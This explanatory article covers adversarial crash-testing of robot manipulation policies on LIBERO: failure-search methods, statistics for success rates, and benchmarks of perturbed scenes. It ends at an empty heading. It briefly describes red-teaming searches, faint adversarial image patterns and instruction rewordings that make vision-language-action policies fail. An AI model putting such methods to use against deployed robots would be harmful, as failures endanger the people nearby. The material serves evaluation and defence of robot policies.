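# Adversarial crash-testing of robot manipulation policies: searching for states that induce failure

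## Robot policies, success rates and searches for failure

Adversarial crash-testing evaluates a robot by searching for situations in which it fails. In robot manipulation, the branch of robotics concerned with grasping and moving objects, the test examines a *policy*, which is the program (usually a neural network) that turns camera images and other inputs into robot motions. Researchers normally judge a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed over a fixed set of starting scenes. A crash test keeps the policy unchanged while an automated search shifts objects, lamps and cameras until it finds arrangements in which that policy misses the object or drops it.

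The approach came from testing aircraft systems and self-driving cars. Random trials seldom produce accidents, so engineers in those fields developed methods such as adaptive stress testing, which searches for sequences of disturbances that end in a simulated collision.

### Policies and rollouts

Most of the policies in this literature are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to relate pictures to text, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. This training raises the probability the network assigns to the demonstrator's action, given the same images and instruction. The resulting policy works best in situations close to those in the recordings. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) remark in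 *π0.5* that researchers still typically evaluate VLAs in surroundings that closely match the training data, so a policy can score highly without being tested in unfamiliar ones.

In *OpenVLA* (2024), an action is seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the network takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs a "chunk" of fifty future actions at once.

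A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. It begins from an *initial state*, meaning the positions and properties of the robot, objects, camera and lights at the start. The policy receives images and outputs a chunk of actions, the robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the cycle repeats with new camera images until the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time. If the robot carries out eight actions per cycle, a rollout of 240 steps takes thirty cycles. Early slips matter because they change the images the policy receives later. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and pushes the bowl aside, the next images show a scene that may resemble nothing in the policy's training data.

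Scoring is pass or fail. Most of these studies use the simulated benchmark *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which defines each goal as a list of conditions, such as On(A, B) or Open(X), and stops the simulation as soon as all of them hold. A robot that carries a bowl most of the way and drops it gets the same zero as one that never touches it.

The time limit also affects the result, because a slow rollout can fail under a short limit and pass under a longer one. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, the documentation of a software package that runs these tests, gives the length of the longest training demonstration in each group of tasks as the lower bound for the limit. For one group that bound is 220 steps, and the package's example settings are 240 steps for one policy and 480 for another.

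### LIBERO and its headline score

LIBERO began as a benchmark for something else. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. VLA researchers took over the tasks and dropped the sequence. Of the 130 tasks they mostly use forty, in four suites of ten, with a single simulated arm:

- LIBERO-Spatial: every task is to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and the instruction picks one out by its location.
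- LIBERO-Object: each task is to pick up a different item and put it in a basket.
- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same, and the goal changes.
- LIBERO-Long: the tasks are longer and combine several kinds of knowledge.

Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training and about 50 stored initial states for testing. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) ran their policy, OpenVLA-OFT, for 50 rollouts on each of the ten tasks in a suite, or 500 per suite and 2,000 across all four. The suite success rates were 97.6%, 98.4%, 97.9% and 94.5%. They average to the headline figure of 97.1%, which means roughly 58 of the 2,000 rollouts failed.

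The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each suite (fine-tuning is further training of an existing policy on a small set of new data), so the average covers four sets of weights. They also tested several saved versions from each training run and reported the best, which probably raises the score a little. The separate copies do not seem to explain the high score, since Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) list 97.6% in *LIBERO-Plus* for a version trained on all four suites together.

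A bigger reservation is that the stored states differ very little from one another. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the starting region declared for the target object in each task file with the object's actual starting positions in the stored files. In LIBERO-Object, the declared region is a 5 cm square, but the stored positions spread over at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks the target always starts at the same point. The table lists the spreads from this audit, the demonstration lengths from RLinf and the OpenVLA-OFT scores from Kim and colleagues.

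| Suite | Longest demonstration (steps) | Spread of the target's stored positions | OpenVLA-OFT success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 2.9 cm on average | 97.6% |
| Object | 280 | 0.0–1.9 cm | 98.4% |
| Goal | 300 | 3.0 cm on average | 97.9% |
| Long | 520 | 4.9 cm on average | 94.5% |

Allada and colleagues tested whether the missing variation could matter on one LIBERO-Object task. They gave a hand-written controller no camera image, only the average stored positions of the target and the basket, and it succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they drew the target's position from the whole declared square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. The same controller solved all 30 new scenes once it received the true positions, so the drop was not due to harder scenes. Remembered positions would therefore have been enough for most of the original score on that task, though a test of one task and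 one hand-written controller does not establish that any trained policy relies on them. It is reasonable to suspect that some do, given that Fei and colleagues saw scores fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the scene.

### The policies that recur

Four policies come up again and again in the crash-testing studies:

- OpenVLA (2024) is an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. It averages 76.5% on LIBERO.
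- OpenVLA-OFT (2025) is the same base model after a better fine-tuning recipe, which lets it produce a whole chunk of actions in one pass. This is the 97.1% policy.
- π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and turns random noise into a chunk of actions over ten small steps, a technique called flow matching. It averages 94.2%.
- π0.5 (2025) is its successor. The company trained it on a mixture of data from many robots, the web and human instructions, and it has cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from that data.

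A variant called π0-FAST, which outputs its actions as discrete tokens much as a language model outputs words, also appears in several comparisons.

All of these have newer counterparts at the end of 2026. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a hosted service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), while π0 and π0.5 remain available as public code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists π0.7 among the newer models and reports that it folded clothes on two industrial arms after learning the task only on much smaller hardware. Other developers have also introduced models, including Xiaomi-Robotics-0, X-VLA and StarVLA-α, which appear in the reference list of *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026).

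Researchers' tests lag behind these releases. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still used π0.5 and two versions of it fine-tuned on less data as its LIBERO policies. It tested the newer LingBot-VLA-v2 and FastWAM only on RoboTwin, a different simulated benchmark. Of the four recurring policies, π0.5 is the closest to current, and results on OpenVLA are mainly of historical interest.

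### How a search works

A search for failures needs a target policy (the policy under test, which stays unchanged), a set of scene parameters with limits, a failure test, a budget of rollouts and a rule for choosing the next scene. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up on LIBERO-Spatial.

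Scene parameters are the numbers that describe an initial state and that the search may change. Zhao and colleagues use 25. Six set the camera's position and angle, three set the lamp's position, and six set the colours of the table background and reflected highlights. The remaining ten are table coordinates, two for each of five objects.

The limits on scene parameters need to be set with some care. When the researchers drew every parameter uniformly from its whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that 3,200 rollouts turned up no scene in which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A search over scenes that strange finds failures everywhere, and researchers learn very little from them.

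The benchmark's own success check decides whether a rollout failed, but a single rollout is weak evidence about a scene. π0 and π0.5 start each chunk of actions from fresh random noise, so two rollouts from an identical initial state can end differently. The search therefore looks for scenes with a high *failure probability*. If θ stands for the scene parameters and s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failure probability at θ is the average of 1 − s over all the rollouts that could follow from θ.

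Zhao and colleagues estimate the policy's success rate in each scene from four rollouts. The estimate can therefore take only five values, from 0 to 1 in quarters, and a policy that fails half the time in a scene has a one in sixteen chance of succeeding in all four rollouts. More rollouts per scene would make the estimate more precise but leave fewer scenes. Their budget of 3,200 rollouts covers 800 scenes at four each.

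The methods differ most in how they choose the next scene. The simplest rule samples scenes at random around the default, without using earlier results. Other rules use those results, for example by sampling more densely around scenes where the policy has already done poorly. A *black-box search* uses only the outcomes of rollouts and needs no access to the policy's internals.

Suppose a robot is instructed to pick up the bowl next to the plate and put it on the plate. The search can change the bowl's two table coordinates and the lamp's three coordinates, moving the bowl by at most five centimetres and the lamp by at most half a metre. It has 40 rollouts, enough to run the policy four times in each of ten scenes.

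All four rollouts succeed in the default scene, and all four succeed again when the search moves the bowl three centimetres to the left. For the third scene, the search returns the bowl to its usual place and lowers the lamp, so that a shadow falls across the table, and one rollout in four fails. The search in this example keeps the worst scene found so far and alters it slightly, so the fourth scene keeps the low lamp and again moves the bowl three centimetres to the left. Three of the four rollouts then fail, with the gripper closing on the shadow beside the bowl.

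Neither change alone caused many failures, so a tester who varied one thing at a time would have passed the policy on both. The search uses its remaining six scenes to test near this combination, then returns a list of scenes with their estimated failure probabilities. It can also report a *search failure rate*, the share of its own tests that ended in failure, but that figure depends on which scenes it tested and can't replace a success rate.

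Zhao and colleagues' search changes the scene, keeps the wording of the instruction fixed, and has the simulator render the images in the usual way. Two better-known ways of making a VLA fail alter the camera image or the instruction instead. In the first, an attacker computes a faint pattern and adds it to the image, so the policy acts on a picture that no ordinary scene would produce. As an example of the second, Zhao and colleagues mention Q-DIG, which generates instructions that describe the task accurately but still cause a VLA to fail.

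The changed scene should be one the robot could meet in ordinary use, such as one where somebody has put the bowl a little further left or moved a lamp, so that failure requires no attacker. An unconstrained search can move the bowl so far from the plate that "next to the plate" no longer describes it. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a repair step, which moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes the instruction true again. The task can still be impossible in a repaired scene if the arm cannot reach the bowl or another object blocks the way. A failure counts against the policy only in a *solvable scene*, which is one where some controller or person can complete the task.

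## What a success rate and a search result each measure

A policy can have both a high benchmark success rate and a high search failure rate, and both can be accurate, because they average over different distributions of scenes. If p(θ) is the failure probability in scene θ and μ(θ) is how often the benchmark uses that scene, the benchmark estimates the average failure probability, Σ μ(θ)p(θ), and its success rate is one minus that estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) also treats tests on real robots as estimating mean performance over a distribution of objects, lighting and positions. A worst-case search looks for the scene with the largest p(θ), however rarely that scene occurs. Its failure rate is Σ q(θ)p(θ), where q(θ) is how often the search chose scene θ.

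In a hypothetical workspace of 100 equal cells, the bowl can start in any cell. The policy fails 80% of the time when the bowl starts in one of four cells (a positional blind spot) and 2% of the time when it starts elsewhere.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate with uniform starts | 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 2% | 5.1%, so 94.9% success |
| Failure probability in the worst cell | the larger of 80% and 2% | 80% |
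| Search failure rate with 60% of tests in the bad cells | 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 2% | 48.8% |

If the search had run only 30% of its tests in the bad cells, it would have found a failure rate of 25.4% for the same policy. Search failure rates therefore can't be used to rank two policies unless both searches tested the same scenes.

Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the user. The robot will fail about one time in twenty for someone who leaves the bowl anywhere on the table, but four times in five for someone who puts it in the bad cells every morning because the coffee machine is next to them.

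Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, compute a middle ground between a success rate and a search result, the worst average over all distributions within a fixed distance k of the one they tested. For the example, their distance formula gives 5.1% at k = 0, about 10% at k = 0.1, about 20% at k = 1 and the full 80% at k = 24. They developed the method to choose between walking policies for a humanoid, and they argue that adversarial tests alone don't reliably predict performance on the real robot. That seems right, since a list of failing scenes doesn't show how often the robot will meet them.

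### How far off a success rate can be

Fifty starts drawn uniformly from the 100 cells have about a 13% chance (0.96^50) of missing all four bad cells. On average, two of the fifty land in a bad cell and lead to one or two failures, which are hard to distinguish from the one failure expected from the other 96 cells.

Testing more starting positions helps only if they come from the whole workspace. If a benchmark's stored positions all sit in one small patch, as they do in parts of LIBERO, that patch may contain no bad cell. The policy will then score about 98% however many rollouts the tester runs.

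Several recent robotics papers report a 95% Wilson interval to account for chance error in a success count. The interval is calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. It gives sensible ranges even near 0% and 100%, which is why *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) uses it for policies that rarely succeed. The intervals are wide at the sample sizes common in robotics. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates them for ten trials: ten successes are compatible with a true rate from 72% to 100%, and five with a rate from 24% to 76%. For 47 successes in 50 trials, the interval is 84% to 98%.

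Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts in the worst case, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The survey also cites an example with twenty rollouts per policy, in which an 18-point lead still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading policy was the worse one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without inflating the error rate. It needs up to 70% fewer rollouts than a standard fixed-size comparison.

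An interval covers only the randomness that the test sampled. Suppose the fifty starts have missed the bad cells, and the tester runs each start 16 times. The 800 rollouts will show about 98% success with an interval of roughly 97% to 99%, which excludes the true 94.9%. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) uses this layout, with 24 tasks, 30 fixed scenes per task and 16 random seeds per scene. The layout suits that study's aim of finding out whether another attempt from the same start would succeed, but the extra seeds add no new scenes.

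Even on identical scenes, the policy's own randomness changes the measured success rate. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the average moved by 2–3% between repeated runs, which is as large as many of the improvements claimed for new policies.

An interval around the success rate also doesn't correct for a faulty success check. In the benchmark used in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation*, five of the 200 scenes register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot has done anything meaningful, so a policy that never moved would score 2.5%.

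### Recovering the average from search data

A tester who knows q can use importance sampling to recover the average failure rate from a biased search, weighting each test by μ(θ)/q(θ).

Suppose the example search runs 1,000 tests. About 600 fall in the bad cells and produce 480 failures, and the other 400 produce 8. The search tested the bad cells 15 times as often as their 4% share calls for, so each test there is given a weight of 0.04/0.60 = 1/15. Each test elsewhere is given a weight of 0.96/0.40 = 2.4. The weighted failures total 480/15 + 8 × 2.4 = 51.2, a failure rate of 5.1% over the 1,000 tests.

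The estimate is right on average but barely more precise than one from uniform testing, with a standard error of 0.68 percentage points against 0.70 for 1,000 uniform tests. The ordinary cells account for more than a third of the failures that a user would meet, but the search found only eight of those. The best split for estimating the average would put about 21% of the tests in the bad cells, and a search tuned to find as many failures as possible puts far more there.

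The method is useful when failures are very rare. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot whose policy fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs under uniform testing. They trained a small network to predict risk and used it to choose the terrain. The original policy then failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with the around 43 failures expected from uniform testing.

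The same group's estimates from trials on a physical arm were much less precise. The researchers ran 50 risk-biased trials in which a π0.5 policy had to put a banana on a plate. The weighted failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for their improved version (1.3% to 6.6%). Because the weights were very uneven, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was 12.4, so the 50 trials carried roughly as much information about the average as a dozen equally weighted ones. With so few, even those intervals may be too narrow.

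Weighting also fails if q leaves out scenes that μ contains. If the search tested only the four bad cells, the weighted estimate would be 3.2% and would omit the failures in the other 96 cells without any warning. As He and colleagues point out, reweighting cannot recover scenes that the search never selected.

The usual way to limit the weights is to draw a share α of the tests from the search and the rest from μ. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* that no weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). The example search is equivalent to such a mixture, because aiming 58% of the tests at the bad cells and drawing 42% uniformly puts 60% in the bad cells overall. The cap is then 2.4, which is the weight of the ordinary cells. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to estimate rare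 errors by language models.

Weighted results also need their own confidence limit, because the standard binomial limit assumes that every test contributes 0 or 1, while a weighted failure contributes its weight. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement from the observed variance and the largest possible weight. For the example's 1,000 tests, it puts the average failure rate below 9.0% with 95% confidence, while the binomial limit for 1,000 uniform tests with 51 failures would be about 6.4%. In their simulation of a braking car, the weighted limit converged faster than the binomial one. Which limit does better probably depends on how tightly the failures cluster. The weighted limit does best when the search distribution matches the failing region, and in the example too many failures lie outside the area where that distribution is concentrated.

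### Why weighting breaks down in many dimensions

The weighting needs more tests the further q moves from μ. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, the number needed is about e^D, where D = Σ μ(θ) ln(μ(θ)/q(θ)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the two distributions. With many fewer tests, the estimate has a substantial chance of being far off.

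In the 100-cell example, D is 0.73 and e^D is about 2. The divergences of independent parameters add, so the required number of rollouts multiplies with each one. If a search shifted each of 25 independent scene parameters as strongly as the example shifts the bowl's position, D would be about 18.3 and the estimate would need around 90 million rollouts. Zhao and colleagues' search on LIBERO has 25 parameters and a budget of 3,200 rollouts.

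That figure applies to a search that shifts all 25 parameters. If a search shifts two and draws the other 23 from μ, only those two contribute to the figure. The relative error of an estimate of a rare failure rate depends on the divergence between q and the distribution of failing scenes, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates. Choosing q well therefore reduces the number of samples needed but does not remove the exponential growth, because q has to match the failing scenes in every parameter that matters.

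The tester also has to know q(θ) for every scene tested. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula for searches that change q as they run, provided the tester records q at each step. If the search also repairs its scenes, as Zhao and colleagues' does, the recorded distribution no longer describes the scenes the robot faced.

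### Sampling varied failures

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) argued in *RADIUM* that importance sampling fails in high-dimensional searches, and they also objected to searching for the single worst case. Such a search tends to return the same failure repeatedly, and a policy trained on that failure overfits to it. Their method collects a varied set of failures that are also reasonably likely to occur.

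The search samples scenes in proportion to μ(θ) · exp(−[J* − J(θ)]₊), where μ(θ) is the ordinary likelihood of scene θ, J(θ) is the cost of the rollout, J* is the cost that counts as failure, and the bracket is close to zero once the cost reaches J*. A failing scene keeps roughly its ordinary likelihood, while a scene that falls short of failure is down-weighted exponentially in the shortfall. At each step, the sampler proposes a small change to a scene and accepts or rejects it at random, with odds that favour the higher-scoring scene. It starts from ordinary scenes and gradually increases the weight of the cost term, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first kind of failure it finds.

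If the policy failed 81% of the time in one of the four bad cells and 80% in the other three, a worst-case search would ideally return the first cell every time. A RADIUM-style sampler would visit all four about equally often, but it needs a graded measure of how badly each trial went, and most manipulation benchmarks record only pass or fail.

The sampler uses only ratios between scores, so it avoids the troublesome weights but doesn't produce an overall failure rate. Dawson and colleagues measured that separately, on 1,000 fresh scenes drawn from μ. RADIUM also retrains the policy between searches, and the failure rate for a simulated racing car fell from 4.4% to 0.6%. On a physical car at one-tenth scale, it fell from 25% to 5% in 20 trials of each policy. The paper calls this a fivefold improvement, but the trials produced only five failures before retraining and one after, and the Wilson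 intervals (11% to 47% and 1% to 24%) overlap. The original policy also failed much more often on the physical car than in simulation.

### Getting the same answer twice

Two laboratories that follow the same protocol can report different risks for the same system. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, applied a well-known importance-sampling method for testing self-driving cars to the same driving program 100 times. Every run met its stopping rule, but the 100 risk estimates all differed, and the number of tests varied widely between runs.

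Repeated estimates of the same risk can differ enough to reverse a comparison between two controllers. Researchers pushed a simulated two-legged robot while it walked under each of two controllers, and estimated each controller's risk of a fall 35 times. When each estimate for one controller was paired with each estimate for the other, the controller with the higher risk had the lower estimate in 35 of the 1,225 pairs.

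Weng and colleagues propose rounding estimates so that repeated tests are more likely to agree. All laboratories divide the possible results into the same fixed-width intervals, and each reports the midpoint of the interval its estimate falls in. With intervals one percentage point wide and centred on whole numbers, estimates of 4.9% and 5.3% both become 5%. Estimates of 5.4% and 5.6% still become different numbers, so agreement is likely but not guaranteed. Rounding also adds an error of up to half the interval's width. As an extreme case of this trade-off between repeatability and accuracy, Weng and colleagues describe a test that is perfectly repeatable because it ignores the robot and always returns the same number.

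In the 2024 version, Capito and colleagues needed 145,800 simulated tests of a pendulum to guarantee an error below ten percentage points and a 60% chance that repeats would agree, although in practice every repeat agreed. Weng and colleagues reduced the number of tests by using the observed variance to decide when to stop. On the driving test, 95 of 100 pairs of runs agreed exactly, with about 80 times fewer tests than the original procedure used on average. They also measured how precisely a physical humanoid's arm returned to the same point. They repeated the whole procedure 200 times, with about 600 movements each time, and got the same result in 196 of the repeats.

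These methods make an average repeatable. Rounding does nothing for a search that reports individual scenes, where chance causes a different problem.

### Failures that are only bad luck

A search tests many scenes a few times each and keeps the ones that look worst. Some of those will be ordinary scenes in which the policy happened to do badly.

Zhao and colleagues' search ran four rollouts in each scene. If 1,000 scenes all had a true failure probability of 0.1, the chance of exactly three failures in any one scene would be 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036, so about 3.6 scenes would show a 75% failure rate. A tester who reported those scenes as discoveries at that rate would overstate their failure probability more than sevenfold.

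How much this matters depends on how rare the truly bad scenes are. If the policy really fails 80% of the time in 40 of the 1,000 scenes, about 16 of those will show three failures in four trials, as will 3.5 ordinary scenes by chance. If only four scenes are that bad, fewer than two of them will show it, and roughly two-thirds of the apparent discoveries will be due to chance. That share grows as policies improve and bad scenes become rarer, unless failures in ordinary scenes become rarer too.

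The same selection inflates success rates when developers report the best of several saved versions, as Kim and colleagues did with OpenVLA-OFT. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports the best of three versions, with 20 real rollouts per task, and acknowledges that its Wilson intervals don't account for this selection.

A little extra testing corrects this. The tester re-runs each scene that the search found, using fresh random seeds, and reports only the new rollouts. An unlucky scene from the example would fail about twice in 20 new attempts, while a genuinely bad one would fail about 16 times. The total must exclude the original four rollouts, because the search selected the scene for its three failures in them. Including them would give the unlucky scene five failures in 24, or 21%, about twice its true failure rate.

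### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that 50 rollouts from independent, uniformly sampled starts all succeed. The binomial limit that Dietrich and colleagues use as their baseline then puts the average failure rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The limit applies only to the average failure rate, which would be exactly 1% for a policy that always failed in one of the hundred cells and never failed elsewhere.

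An adaptive search that finds no failures doesn't justify even that limit, because it chooses each scene based on earlier results and may have run all its rollouts in one small region where the policy succeeds. The result shows only that this search found no failure from this starting point with this many rollouts.

Ruling out bad cells requires testing every cell. Running four rollouts in each of the 100 cells takes 400 rollouts, and a cell that fails 80% of the time would pass all four with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Dividing 25 scene parameters into ten intervals each would give 10²⁵ cells, so any claim about the untested ones depends on the assumption that neighbouring scenes behave alike. Finding no failures is stronger evidence that the policy has no bad cells if the same search, with the same budget, has already found failures in a comparable policy.

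## Fixed sets of altered scenes

Testers can measure how much a benchmark score depends on familiar scenes without searching for failures. They choose a set of changes in advance, such as a new camera angle or a different place for a bowl, and run every policy on the same altered scenes. The results can therefore be used to rank policies, which is generally not true of failure rates from a search. They also show how much a score drops when the changes weren't chosen to target a particular policy's weaknesses.

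### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus by altering LIBERO's scenes in seven ways. They tested ten policies: OpenVLA, three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST, NORA, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. For each change, the table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten policies, in percentage points, and the success rates of two of them.

| Change | What the designers altered | Average drop | OpenVLA-OFT (originally 97.1%) | π0 (originally 94.2%) |
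|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance, position, angle | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose | joint angles of the arm | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | blur, colour jitter | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | extra objects, or target moved | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Instruction | wording | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | textures of walls and table | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

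Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose cause most of the drops in success rate from about 95% to below 30%. UniVLA's success rate, for instance, drops from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera changes.

Only some of the changes are modest, though Fei and colleagues describe them all that way. One camera test turns the camera in place by 2° to 10°, as a knock might. Others move it up to twice as far from the scene or swing it around the table by as much as 75°. The camera score pools all of these tests, so it probably overstates how much a knock to the camera would reduce performance.

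A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a good deal. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and a version without it had a success rate of only 16.8% under the camera changes. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts using the wrist view when the outside camera was blacked out, but success was close to zero when both cameras were.

Fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful rollouts from altered scenes raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the starting pose. Few of the altered-camera scenes can have been impossible, given the 92.8% success rate. However, the training scenes came from the same generator as the test scenes, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of camera change.

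A policy can look robust to a change because it ignores the input that changed, and two follow-up tests suggest that this helps explain the small drop for reworded instructions. In the first, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its score on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, apparently because it could identify the item to fetch from the scene alone. In the second, they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce on the same table. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

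### Moved, replaced and missing objects

The layout score in LIBERO-Plus combines the effects of adding objects to the table and moving the target. Adding objects reduced several policies' performance very little, while moving the target reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested a robot arm on picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle normally stands. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the arm's motion. When they moved objects from their usual places, the arm still went to the old position.

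Zhou and colleagues present these as qualitative observations, which show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. They did measure how distance affected success rates. Those of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5's stayed above zero until roughly 0.4. *RageVLA* (2026), which describes the released test files, lists shifts of 7 to 35 cm for the settings labelled 0.1 to 0.5. On that scale, 0.2 units would be 14 cm.

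That is a long way in LIBERO-Object, where a target's stored positions span at most 1.9 cm, so failure alone isn't very surprising. The reach towards the old position is more informative, because the camera shows the object somewhere else.

The LIBERO-PRO scores for altered instructions and goals warrant more caution. According to *RageVLA*, the benchmark's code takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes, and the usual test programs pass that text to the policy. A policy tested this way would look robust to reworded instructions because it would still receive the original wording. When the goal changes, it would still receive the old goal and would fail because it followed that goal. The position tests keep the original instruction, so this problem doesn't affect them.

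*Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change the scene only before the rollout starts. Neither tests what happens if someone slides a bowl away while the arm is reaching for it.

### How a constant could stand in for perception

The audit by Allada and colleagues that found the narrow spread in LIBERO-Object also gives a way to measure the opportunity for memorising positions before anyone trains a policy. They define an object's *placement radius*, R, as the radius of the smallest disc that contains all its stored positions. If R is no larger than a given distance δ, the centre of the disc lies within δ of every position the object takes in the test; if R is larger, no point does.

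Suppose the gripper can still pick up the object when it arrives up to δ off target. A robot could then go to the centre of the disc every time without ever locating the object. It would need to remember one point per task and identify which task it was doing, which it could do from the instruction or the general look of the scene.

In six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, R is zero, so even a gripper with no tolerance could rely on a remembered point. If the stored positions filled the 5 cm square declared in the task files, R would be 3.5 cm, the distance from the square's centre to a corner. The hand-written controller that reached for a remembered average failed far more often with the full square (p = 0.0007).

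The value of δ for a real gripper is harder to determine. When Allada and colleagues moved the target by increasing distances, some outcomes changed even at the smallest step. They varied the direction and initial state along with the distance, so the experiment doesn't yield a single tolerance. R therefore measures how easy a shortcut would be, but a small R doesn't by itself predict what a policy will do.

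Allada and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that any trained policy exploits the defect, but such a policy would produce misdirected reaches like those in LIBERO-PRO. Fei and colleagues' test with both cameras black is evidence against the policies only replaying a stored path, since a policy that did so would have kept working. However, black images are unlike anything in the training data, so they could disrupt a policy for other reasons. Plausibly, these policies use the images to recognise the task and correct their course, but rely on remembered positions for much of the reach.

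### Disturbances beyond the scene

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) goes beyond changes to the scene. Its 22 disturbances include blurred or partly blocked camera images, distracting text in the instruction, errors in the arm's reported position and delays before commands take effect. Each disturbance has three strengths and is tested on 40 tasks with five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 disturbed rollouts for each of seven policies, plus 200 undisturbed ones.

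| Policy | Undisturbed success rate | Disturbed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% |

Disturbances lower success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. They also change the ranking, though less than the headline comparison suggests. CogACT is one percentage point behind AVA-VLA without disturbances and almost nine points ahead with them. With 200 rollouts, a one-point gap is two rollouts, so their original order may well have been luck. CogACT also overtakes GR00T-N1.7, and the other six policies keep their order. The disturbed scores are therefore most useful for separating policies whose ordinary scores are nearly tied.

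Some policies have specific weaknesses that the averages don't show. Even at its mildest, distracting text in the instruction reduced the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to almost zero, while the other five policies kept 60% to 73% of their undisturbed success. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept about 2% of its undisturbed success rate, while the least affected policy kept 69%. Partly blocking the camera image did the most damage overall, with the policies keeping about a third of their success on average.

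Only two of the 22 disturbances change the simulated scene or its physics, one by adding irrelevant objects and the other by altering how objects move. Policies kept 67% to 79% of their success under these two, more than under any other group of disturbances. A search over object positions would miss most of the weaknesses that Chen and colleagues found, because those weaknesses appear under disturbances to the camera, the instruction, the arm's sensors or its commands.

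The time limit may exaggerate some of the drops, because a disturbance that only slows the arm could turn a success into a failure. Chen and colleagues stop every rollout at 220 steps, even in the Long suite, where *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) allows 520. Their scores without disturbances are high, which suggests that the limit seldom matters in ordinary scenes or that Chen and colleagues count steps differently.

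### Several changes at once

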